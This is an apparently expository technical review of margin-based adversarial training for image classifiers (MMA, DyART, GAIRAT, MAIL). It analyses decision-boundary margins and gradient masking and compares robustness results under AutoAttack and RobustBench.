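Nearly all the margins started close to zero, and both methods raised the average. But under PGD-2.5, many margins stayed near zero throughout training and others grew past 2.5. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under PGD-2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA-3.0. Ding and colleagues conclude that fixed-epsilon training "gives up" on hard images. They link this to their theorem, which does not guarantee that a margin smaller than epsilon will increase.

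With 500 images, a gap of 17 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but most of it is probably a gap in clean accuracy. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, so they are included in the count of margins below 0.05. On the test set, PGD-2.5 misclassified 34.8% of clean images and MMA-3.0 misclassified 17.9%, a difference of 16.9 points. Networks usually make fewer errors on training images, so the test figures don't apply exactly to the histograms.

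So the cause may be simpler than the theorem's explanation. When an MMA network misclassifies an image, it trains on the clean version at full weight until it classifies the image correctly. PGD-2.5 never trains on clean images, and its L2 epsilon of 2.5 is five times the usual value for CIFAR-10. A PGD network trained at an epsilon of 1.0 would have been a stronger baseline, since its clean test accuracy is slightly higher than MMA-3.0's.

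### The lower quartile as d_max rises

In the same paper, Ding and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and reported the quartiles of the distances it found. The 25th percentile is the upper limit for the quarter of images nearest the boundary.

| Training | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
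| MMA-1.0 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 88.4% |
| MMA-2.0 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 | 84.2% |
| MMA-3.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 81.2% |
| PGD-1.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 | 83.8% |
| PGD-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 65.2% |

As d_max rises from 1 to 3, the average distance grows from 0.85 to 1.09, but the 25th percentile falls from 0.32 to 0.21. Images that were already far from the boundary gain the most. The hinge calculation predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that MMA training increases the margin of every image. PGD-1.0 also has a slightly higher 25th percentile than MMA-2.0 at almost the same clean accuracy and average distance. The difference is small for a sample of 1,000 images, but it provides no evidence that choosing a perturbation size for each image protects the closest ones better than a well-chosen fixed epsilon.

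Part of the fall in the 25th percentile comes from the fall in clean accuracy. Misclassified images have a margin of zero, and their share rises from 11.6% under MMA-1.0 to 18.8% under MMA-3.0. They therefore fill more of the bottom quarter, which lowers the percentile even if no correctly classified image moves closer to the boundary.

The robust accuracies on the full test set separate the two effects. For example, clean accuracy minus robust accuracy at 0.5 is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but with a margin below 0.5.

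| Training | Misclassified | Correct, margin below 0.5 | Margin 0.5 to 1.5 | Margin above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-1.0 | 12.0% | 21.8% | 50.6% | 15.6% |
| MMA-3.0 | 17.9% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 30.2% |
| PGD-2.5 | 34.8% | 9.6% | 19.8% | 35.8% |

The share of images with margins below 0.5, counting errors, rises by only 2 points between MMA-1.0 and MMA-3.0. Within that group, errors rise by 6 points and correct but vulnerable images fall by 4. In both this pair of networks and the second pair, trained with other random seeds, the network with the larger d_max misclassifies more images and has fewer correct ones just inside the boundary.

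This is hardly an excuse when the question is about small margins. An image whose margin shrinks from 0.1 to zero has lost all of it, and counts as an error even without an attacker. But these figures can't show which images became errors, because Ding and colleagues report distributions and don't follow individual test images from one network to another.

PGD-2.5 is the extreme case, with the largest average of the five networks and by far the most errors.

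On MNIST, raising d_max from 2 to 6 increases the average L2 distance from 2.15 to 2.76, while the 25th percentile stays between 1.81 and 1.86. The error rate still rises from 0.7% to 2.3%, but the additional errors are too few to affect the quartile. The trade-off between large and small margins is apparently much milder when almost every image can have a wide margin.

### Which way the boundary moves in one training step

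Histograms and quartiles show where the margins end up. Xu and colleagues looked at how they change during training. They define the speed of the decision boundary relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin grows:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{d}{dt}\,d_{\theta(t)}(x,y)=\nabla_\theta d\cdot\theta'(t).$$

This speed is the margin gradient from earlier multiplied by the rate at which training changes the weights. It is positive when the boundary is moving away from the image and negative when the boundary is approaching.

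Xu and colleagues measured the speed under fixed-epsilon training on CIFAR-10, using 10-step PGD with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. They started from two partly trained ResNet-18 models. One had had ordinary training and reached 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The other had had adversarial training and reached 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. They trained each model for one step on one batch of images and computed the margin and the speed for the correctly classified images in that batch.

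In the first network, the boundary was moving toward 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255. In the second, it was moving toward 29.4% of them. These images were in the batch, so the training step was supposed to make the network more robust on them.

A random change to the weights would shrink about half of the margins, so the training step does much better than chance, but it still shrinks the margins of more than a quarter of the images nearest the boundary. There are two possible reasons. The attack at 8/255 overshoots the boundary for all of these images, and a step that lowers the loss beyond the boundary can bring the boundary closer. Or the step may increase one image's margin at the expense of another's. The overshoot is larger in the first network because most margins there are below 4/255. If overshooting were the main cause, the share of shrinking margins should be clearly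 higher in that network than in the second, but the shares are almost equal. This is weak evidence for conflict between images.

The measurement covers only one batch and gives an instantaneous rate, whereas a real step has a finite length. Xu and colleagues scaled the speeds to make the largest 1, so the results don't show how much margin the losing images lost. They also don't show whether those images regained it in later steps. Each speed is measured at the nearest boundary point that the FAB attack found, which may be only locally nearest. In L-infinity, Xu and colleagues left out about 15% of correctly classified images because 100 iterations of FAB didn't find a point that passed their checks.

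They also had to replace the network's batch normalization, which makes an image's scores depend on the other images in the batch during training. This makes the boundary differ between training and testing. They used group normalization instead, which avoids this problem, but most networks in robustness research use batch normalization.

A longer experiment showed that the result wasn't limited to a single batch. Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of network from scratch and measured the share of vulnerable images with negative speed at every step, leaving out the first ten epochs, when too few images were classified correctly. The share fell during training but never reached zero. They didn't make the same measurement for MMA training, so this work doesn't show whether training at the nearest boundary point causes fewer vulnerable images to lose margin.

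### Whether every small margin should grow

For some images, it is acceptable for a small margin to shrink, although we have counted this as a failure so far. If a photograph of a dog is mislabeled "cat", a good classifier will disagree with the label, so the margin should be zero. An image that looks equally like a cat and a dog should probably lie close to the boundary.

Enlarging the margin of a mislabelled image can shrink the margins of its correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose three images of dogs lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and the middle one is labelled as a cat. A flexible network can fit this label with a small "cat" region from 0.9 to 1.1, which gives the mislabelled image a margin of 0.1 and the other two margins of 0.9. If training widens the region to run from 0.6 to 1.4, the mislabelled image's margin grows to 0.4, the other two margins shrink to 0.6, and the network will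 misclassify any new image of a dog that falls between 0.6 and 1.4.

This change lowers the sum of the three margins from 1.9 to 1.6, so maximizing the average margin would discourage it. The change also lowers the sum of exp(−3R) from 0.88 to 0.63, so minimizing this loss, which protected the vulnerable image in the earlier example, would now encourage it. A support vector machine required to fit every label would widen the region further. Methods that give more weight to examples with small margins can do more damage when a label is wrong.

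It is unclear how often this matters in practice, but it might show up in robust overfitting, where a network's robust accuracy on test images falls if adversarial training goes on too long. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, describe two conflicting explanations from earlier work. One is that the network memorises training images with a large loss. The other is that overfitting comes from images with a small loss, together with growing differences in loss between images as training goes on. If the first explanation is right, pushing hard on the images nearest the boundary could make overfitting worse. Xu and colleagues also saw robust overfitting in their longer experiment, while fewer and fewer vulnerable images were losing margin. They leave open whether the two are connected, but their result is a reason to be careful about treating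 growing margins on the training set as progress.

We can't tell from an example's margin whether it is mislabelled or just unusual. A mislabelled image of a dog and a clear image of an unusual dog may both lie 0.05 from the boundary, but training should move the boundary away from only the second.

### Excessive margins

The margin around an image can also be too large. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training moves a deep network's boundary farther than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy.

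The "margin" in the paper's title is the distance to the boundary in one particular direction, which may not be the shortest distance. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit to the left of an image and 3 units to its right. Moving the right-hand boundary out to 5 units leaves the shortest distance at 1, so it adds no robustness, but the extra 2 units may contain real images of another class.

This suggests that training could avoid the extra distance without losing robustness. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli did so by adding deliberately mislabelled "helper" examples to the training data, which presumably keep the boundary from moving too far out. They report notably higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, and a better trade-off between the two than existing defences.

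The work on moderate-margin training found that raising epsilon gives more examples an excessive margin in some direction, especially examples near the decision boundary. Their perturbed versions land well past the boundary, among natural images of another class. An image can therefore have too small a margin in its most vulnerable direction and too large a margin in another.

Minimum-norm training should cause less of this excess, since it doesn't push an image with a margin of 1/255 out to 8/255. That would also fit the high clean accuracy of MMA networks. This is still a conjecture, because neither Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's result nor the one on moderate margins comes from a comparison with MMA or DDN training.

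## Training methods that put small margins first

Xu and colleagues designed Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) to prioritise the images closest to the decision boundary, because fixed-epsilon training was shrinking many of their margins. Other groups used less computation by keeping the fixed-epsilon attack and changing only how much each image counts in the loss.

### The cost of a small margin

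DyART gives a correctly classified image with margin R the cost

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\frac1\alpha\,e^{-\alpha R}, & R<r_0\\ 0, & R\ge r_0.\end{cases}$$

The slope of this cost is $-e^{-\alpha R}$, which is steepest at small margins. To first order, a training step that changes the margins by $\Delta R_i$ lowers the total cost only if $\sum_i e^{-\alpha R_i}\Delta R_i$ is positive. An image on the boundary has a weight of 1 in that sum and images farther away have less, so a decrease in a small margin is harder to offset with an increase in a large one. Images with margins beyond the cutoff r₀ drop out, as those beyond d_max do in MMA training.

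This preference is mild at the scale of L-infinity margins. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. An image just inside the cutoff then has a weight of 0.83, so it must gain 1.21 units of margin to offset one unit lost by an image on the boundary. With α = 8, it would have to gain 1.65 units. With α = 0, all images inside the cutoff count equally, and training raises their average margin.

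### A boundary that is cheaper to find

To compute R, DyART needs the nearest boundary point. The FAB attack finds it by approximating the boundary between the true class and each other class at every iteration, which takes as many backward passes as there are classes. Xu and colleagues used a soft boundary like the one in MMA training instead, with an added constant β that controls how closely it follows the real one:

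$$\Phi(x;\beta)=f_y(x)-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{j\ne y}\exp\big(\beta f_j(x)\big).$$

The soft margin is the distance from the image to the nearest point where Φ is zero, and it is again a lower bound on the true margin. Xu and colleagues set β to 5, which cuts the largest possible gap between Φ and the ordinary logit margin to a fifth of its value at β = 1, the setting that corresponds to MMA training. With ten classes, the largest gap is then 0.44. In the earlier example, where the true class scored 5 and nine wrong classes all scored 3, MMA's soft loss put the image past the boundary. With β = 5, Φ is about 1.56, so the image has a positive soft margin.

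Each class has only one soft boundary around it, so the adapted FAB search needs one backward pass per iteration. On CIFAR-10, its 20 iterations take 20 backward passes, while the original attack would take 200.

After twenty iterations, Xu and colleagues keep a point if Φ is within 0.1 of zero and the gradient has the right sign for more than 90% of the pixel values that moved the full distance. About 95% of the points pass. At a true nearest point in L-infinity, the gradient should also be close to zero for all the other pixel values, but that takes far more than twenty iterations, so they don't check for it during training. DyART's points are therefore on the soft boundary, but many of them are probably not even locally nearest.

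### The complete loss

For a batch of n images, the loss is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i}L_{CE}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i:\,\Phi(x_i)>0}h\big(R^{\text{soft}}_i\big).$$

The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean images. The second is multiplied by λ, which is 1,000 on CIFAR-10. With that weight, widening one image's margin by 1/255 lowers that image's part of the second sum by only 3 to 4.

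1. Run the network on the batch and select the images with a positive Φ.
2. Search for each one's nearest soft boundary point with 20 iterations of the adapted FAB.
3. Discard the points that fail the checks or lie beyond r₀.
4. At each remaining point, compute the weight gradient that raises Φ, and multiply it by $e^{-\alpha R}$ divided by the slope of Φ there.
5. Add the gradient of the clean loss and update the weights.

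The margin gradient includes a division by the slope, which MMA training leaves out. With α = 3, the exponential factor varies only between 0.83 and 1, so differences in slope may well affect an image's influence more than differences in margin do.

In DyART, a misclassified image contributes only to the clean loss. An untrained network misclassifies nearly everything, so DyART begins with ten epochs of ordinary training. With a learning rate of 0.1 in this phase, the method trained successfully, but with 0.001, clean accuracy sometimes fell very low and never recovered.

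### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Xu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 with each method and tested it with AutoAttack at five L-infinity perturbation sizes. MAIL-TRADES and GAIRAT are weighting methods, explained below. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epsilon of 8/255 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 16.1 |
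| TRADES | 82.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 21.6 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 83.2 | 74.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 13.8 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 20.8 |

DyART had the highest robust accuracy at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. TRADES was ahead by just under a point at 12/255 and 16/255, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower than DyART's. DyART's lead over fixed-epsilon training is only 0.1 points at 2/255, within the variation the paper reports, but grows to 1.5 points at 8/255 and 4.7 at 16/255. This pattern is odd for a method meant to protect the smallest margins. The likely reason is that DyART keeps widening margins up to 16/255, while fixed-epsilon training attacks only up to 8/255.

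With different settings (α = 5 and r₀ = 20/255), DyART beat TRADES on clean images and at all five perturbation sizes, by about 0.1 points at the three smallest and 2 points at 16/255. But this is one of twelve settings Xu and colleagues list for DyART, compared with only one for TRADES.

Xu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and again tested with AutoAttack. They compared DyART only with methods that had published settings for the data set, which excluded MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL. MART is a fixed-epsilon method that treats misclassified and correctly classified images differently.

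| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epsilon | 48.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 | 16.5 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| TRADES | 46.7 | 37.8 | 29.9 | 16.8 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| MART | 45.5 | 36.7 | 29.2 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| DyART | 49.7 | 39.3 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 10.1 | 5.7 |

DyART has the highest figure in every column. It leads MART by only 0.2 points at 8/255, but by 4 points in clean accuracy.

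### How much the convex cost contributes

The runs with α = 0 are the most informative part of the paper's appendix because they remove only the priority for small margins. All three CIFAR-10 networks below used r₀ = 16/255 and λ = 1,000.

| α | Weight at r₀ | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 36.3 | 21.6 |
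| 3 | 0.83 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 20.8 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 86.4 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 35.1 | 20.1 |

As intended, raising α increases accuracy on clean images and at small perturbation sizes and lowers it at large ones. But the changes are 0.5 to 1.5 points, and at 8/255 the version with no priority did as well as the published one. The effect is larger on Tiny-ImageNet with the cutoff at 32/255, where raising α from 0 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 46.2% to 49.7% and left accuracy at 8/255 unchanged.

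Three differences could explain why DyART did so much better than MMA training: the division by the slope, the tighter soft boundary and the different search for boundary points. Nobody has changed these one at a time. The convex cost function can't be the reason, because with α = 0 both methods treat all margins inside the cutoff equally, and DyART was still almost 11 points more accurate at 8/255. The cutoff isn't the reason either, because a DyART network with r₀ at 32/255, the same value as MMA's d_max, still reached 53.5%.

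DyART reduces the conflict between images that motivated it. In one training step on an ordinarily trained network, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255 under DyART, compared with 29.2% under fixed-epsilon training. Xu and colleagues did not repeat this measurement with α = 0, so the convex cost may not explain the improvement here either.

### Running time and generated data

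On a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 images, one training step took 531 milliseconds with ten-step PGD, 573 with TRADES and 1,171 with DyART. The boundary search accounts for most of the difference, and halving it to ten iterations cut the time to 743 milliseconds. DyART therefore takes about twice as long per training step as TRADES for its half-point lead at 8/255.

The results above use only the original training images. Xu and colleagues also trained a DyART network with 10 million extra images produced by a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose to 93.7%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 63.9% at 8/255 but only to 22.8% at 16/255. They did not train another method on the same images, so these gains are better evidence for the value of the extra data than for DyART.

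### Weighting images by an estimated margin

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which needs no boundary search. It attacks every image with PGD at the usual fixed epsilon and counts the steps κ at which the network is still right. A low count suggests a small margin, so the image gets a large weight in the loss. With ten PGD steps and the usual settings, the weight before rescaling is

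$$\omega=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(4-\kappa)\big).$$

An image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.5 if the attack needs four steps to cause a misclassification, 0.02 if it needs six, and about 0.000006 if the image survives all ten. GAIRAT therefore nearly removes the images that withstand the training attack. The paper justifies this by arguing that such images become the large majority late in training and outweigh the few that still need work, which leads to robust overfitting.

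Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, proposed a smoother estimate. Their method, MAIL, takes the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability, usually measured on the perturbed image. This is the logit margin's counterpart after the network has turned its scores into probabilities. If the gap is m, the weight is

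$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m-b)}}.$$

MAIL-AT applies these weights to standard adversarial training, with γ = 10 and b = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES applies them to the second term of TRADES, with γ = 2 and b = 0.

Both estimates add almost no computation, since the attack has to run anyway. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) also uses margins to save time, by selecting a quarter of each minibatch and running PGD only on those images. With ten PGD steps, this cuts the average number of gradient computations per image from 11 to 3.5, not counting the selection.

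### How the estimates misrank images

A step count is only a crude measure of the distance to the decision boundary. With a step size of 2/255, PGD can reach its limit of 8/255 in four steps. After that, it can only search within the limit, so the difference between a count of five and a count of nine reflects how long the search took, not how far away the boundary is.

The step count also depends on how well the attack works. Wang and colleagues describe an image for which PGD found no adversarial example in 50 steps, because the loss stopped rising at about the 14th. GAIRAT would treat this image as one of the safest in the data set, but a version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size found an adversarial example on the 15th step.

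The logit margin can also be misleading, because it doesn't reflect how fast the scores change as the image is perturbed. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 4 that falls by 1 for every 1/255 of perturbation, and another has a logit margin of 2 that falls by 0.2 over the same distance. The first is 4/255 from the boundary and the second is 10/255, but sorting by logit margin would rank the second as more vulnerable.

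This reversal seems to be uncommon. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) used FAB to estimate the L-infinity margins of 10,000 test images and compared their order with that of the logit margins. For most adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two orders agreed well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At 0.86, about 93% of image pairs are in the same order. The two clear exceptions were an MMA network and a DyART network. Perhaps training that acts on input distances leaves the output scores free to vary, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this. They also measured finished networks, whereas MAIL has to rank images during training.

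### GAIRAT and MAIL under stronger attacks

GAIRAT's original results looked excellent. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-32-10 reached 57.8% against 20-step PGD, compared with 52.0% for standard adversarial training, and lost only about a point of clean accuracy. (These are the best networks saved during training. At the end of training the figures were 53.8% and 46.7%.)

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, changed PGD only by multiplying the network's scores by 10 before computing the loss. This scaling doesn't alter the network's prediction on any input, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 43.9%. Against the network with standard adversarial training, the same change weakened the attack and raised accuracy from 46.7% to 52.6%. Under the strongest attack on each network, accuracy was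 43.3% for GAIRAT and 46.1% for standard adversarial training.

A likely cause is that cross-entropy's gradient pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If two wrong classes differ by 0.3 in score, the attack pushes towards them almost equally, at a ratio of 1.35 to 1. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the ratio 20 to 1, so the attack concentrates on the class it is most likely to reach. Hitaj and colleagues themselves attribute the result to gradient masking, meaning that the weighted loss had left PGD with gradients that don't lead to nearby adversarial examples. Running PGD for 200 steps had not exposed the problem.

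Wang and colleagues then ran AutoAttack. The table below gives their results for a Wide ResNet-32-10 at 8/255, in percentages. The third column of accuracies is for an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epsilon | 87.8 | 49.4 | 53.4 | 48.5 |
| GAIRAT | 86.3 | 58.7 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.8 | 58.9 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
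| TRADES | 86.4 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 53.4 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 53.9 |

GAIRAT is 9 points ahead of fixed-epsilon training under PGD but 8 points behind it under AutoAttack, and almost 12 points behind on a smaller ResNet-18. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise found GAIRAT less robust than standard training under the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) reports that both GAIRAT and MAIL do well against PGD at the expense of robustness to stronger attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* tested GAIRAT against each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately. GAIRAT remained robust to the one that follows the cross-entropy gradient but lost much of its accuracy against the other three, which is consistent with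 gradient masking.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) concedes that its method doesn't defend equally well against all attacks, and argues that no one should expect it to, since it trains against only one. This argument is weak because fixed-epsilon training also used only PGD, yet its accuracy was only one point lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while GAIRAT's was 18 points lower.

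Misranking explains part of the damage, but how steeply the weights vary probably matters more. In GAIRAT the largest possible weight is about 160,000 times the smallest, and in MAIL-AT about 3 million times. Both methods give almost no weight to an image once it withstands the training attack, so little stops the boundary from moving back towards it in directions that PGD doesn't find. In MAIL-TRADES the ratio is at most about 7, and every image also keeps an unweighted clean loss. MAIL-TRADES is the only one of the three that improved on its starting point under AutoAttack, by 0.5 points on the larger network and 2.5 on the smaller. That gain is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues, using different settings, found MAIL-TRADES 4 points behind TRADES.

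### Taking DyART apart

In August 2025, Brooks and colleagues studied which parts of DyART matter. They started with the simple loss of Elsayed and colleagues, which penalises a linear estimate of the margin, and added parts of DyART to it. They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, an improved PGD that is one of AutoAttack's four attacks. For each version, the table shows the percentages for the network with the best APGD-CE result.

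| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| With initial ordinary training | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| With initial training and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.2 | 26.8 | 0 |
| With initial training and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| With FAB distances | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
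| Full DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that the initial training and the exponential cost help, that a more accurate distance doesn't necessarily help, and that an accurate margin gradient helps greatly. The AutoAttack results support much less. None of the additions raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack above 0.13%, so nearly every image had a margin below 8/255 in those networks. The network with 49.3% robust accuracy under APGD-CE had learned to defeat only that attack, much as GAIRAT had learned to defeat one attack.

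The evidence for the exponential cost is weak even under APGD-CE. It made no difference at the original λ of 25. The jump came when λ rose to 1,000, a value Brooks and colleagues didn't try with the simple loss. DyART's results with α = 0 also suggest that the exponential adds little.

The margin gradient is the most plausible reason for DyART's 33.2%, but it is the only component the study never adds by itself. The step to full DyART adds the gradient, the initial training, the exponential cost, FAB and the soft boundary all at once. The failure of the FAB versions is therefore weak evidence against accurate distances, which may help only with the right gradient. Removing one component at a time from full DyART would have been a better test.

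The study also includes no network trained with a fixed epsilon, so it can't show whether 33.2% is good for a VGG-16, or whether ordinary PGD training would have reached it while losing less clean accuracy than DyART's 16 points. DyART was also sensitive to its settings. In the same search, the network with the highest clean accuracy (84.9%) had 0.01% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

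## Results under AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Ding and colleagues' L-infinity network by almost six percentage points, but hardly changed the scores of the L2 networks from MMA and DDN training. The L-infinity network had previously matched Mądry and colleagues' network at 8/255, but fell behind it under AutoAttack.

### The four attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test with no settings to tune. Most papers had relied on PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and either choice can make the attack fail on a network that isn't robust. AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail.

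1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses a different loss and tries to reach one chosen wrong class at a time.
3. Targeted FAB is a version of the minimum-norm attack described earlier. It looks for the nearest boundary with one chosen class at a time.
4. Square Attack searches at random and uses only the network's scores, without any gradients. It may query the network 5,000 times per image.

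The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and the targeted ones go through nine wrong classes one at a time, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

APGD starts with a step size of twice epsilon, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

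The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss addresses the weakness that Hitaj and colleagues exploited in GAIRAT, where multiplying the scores by ten changed the result of the attack. It divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x)=-\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

If the true class scores 5 and the next two classes score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. With scores of 50, 30 and 10, it is still −0.5. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score in the numerator with the chosen class's score and changes the denominator slightly.

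Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13.

### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It allows perturbations of up to 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and up to 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet. It excludes classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because these features can stop standard attacks from working without making the network much more robust.

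AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy found by any other attack. It flags an entry if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since a search without gradients shouldn't find many adversarial examples that they missed. One network's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% under AutoAttack to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times.

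The ranking marks entries that use extra training data, which gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

### Scores of the MMA and DDN networks

The table compares these networks with others trained at a fixed epsilon in the same norm. Engstrom and colleagues released their networks with a software library, and Rice and colleagues stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting. "Reported" is the robust accuracy in the original paper or release. Testing uses an epsilon of 8/255 in L-infinity (0.031 for TRADES) and 0.5 in L2. All figures in the table are percentages.

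| Norm | Training | Architecture | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | MMA, d_max = 32/255 | Wide ResNet-28-4 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| L-infinity | Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| L-infinity | Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| L-infinity | TRADES | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| L-infinity | Rice and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34-20 | 85.3 | 58.0 | 53.4 |
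| L2 | MMA, d_max = 1 | Wide ResNet-28-4 | 88.0 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| L2 | DDN | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| L2 | Rice and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 88.7 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| L2 | Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 90.8 | 70.1 | 69.2 |

The MMA L-infinity network has a robust accuracy of 41.44% in both Croce and Hein's evaluation and the RobustBench leaderboard, compared with the 47.18% that Ding and colleagues reported. It ranks 84th of 99 entries on the leaderboard. None of the L-infinity networks in the table used extra data.

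Most of the DDN network's 1.2-point drop was already known, because Ding and colleagues had measured its robust accuracy at 66.5% with their own attacks. In L2, the MMA and DDN networks are within half a point of each other, and both fixed-epsilon networks are ahead of them. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 leads the DDN network by 1.2 points, with almost the same clean accuracy.

MMA training did better on MNIST. At an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3, its network had 91.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, down from a reported 92.6%. Mądry and colleagues' network had 88.5% and TRADES had 92.8%.

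### Why the L-infinity score fell further

The size of each drop depends partly on how thorough the original test was, and Ding and colleagues' test was unusually thorough. A fairer measure is the gap between the percentage of images classified correctly under APGD-CE alone and the percentage under the full ensemble, because every network then faces the same attacks.

| Network | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | All four |
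|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, L-infinity | 50.1 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, L-infinity | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| MMA, L2 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| DDN, L2 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 66.4 |

The gap is 8.7 points for the MMA L-infinity network, 0.7 to 3.6 points for the four fixed-epsilon L-infinity networks in the earlier table, and less than a point for all four L2 networks.

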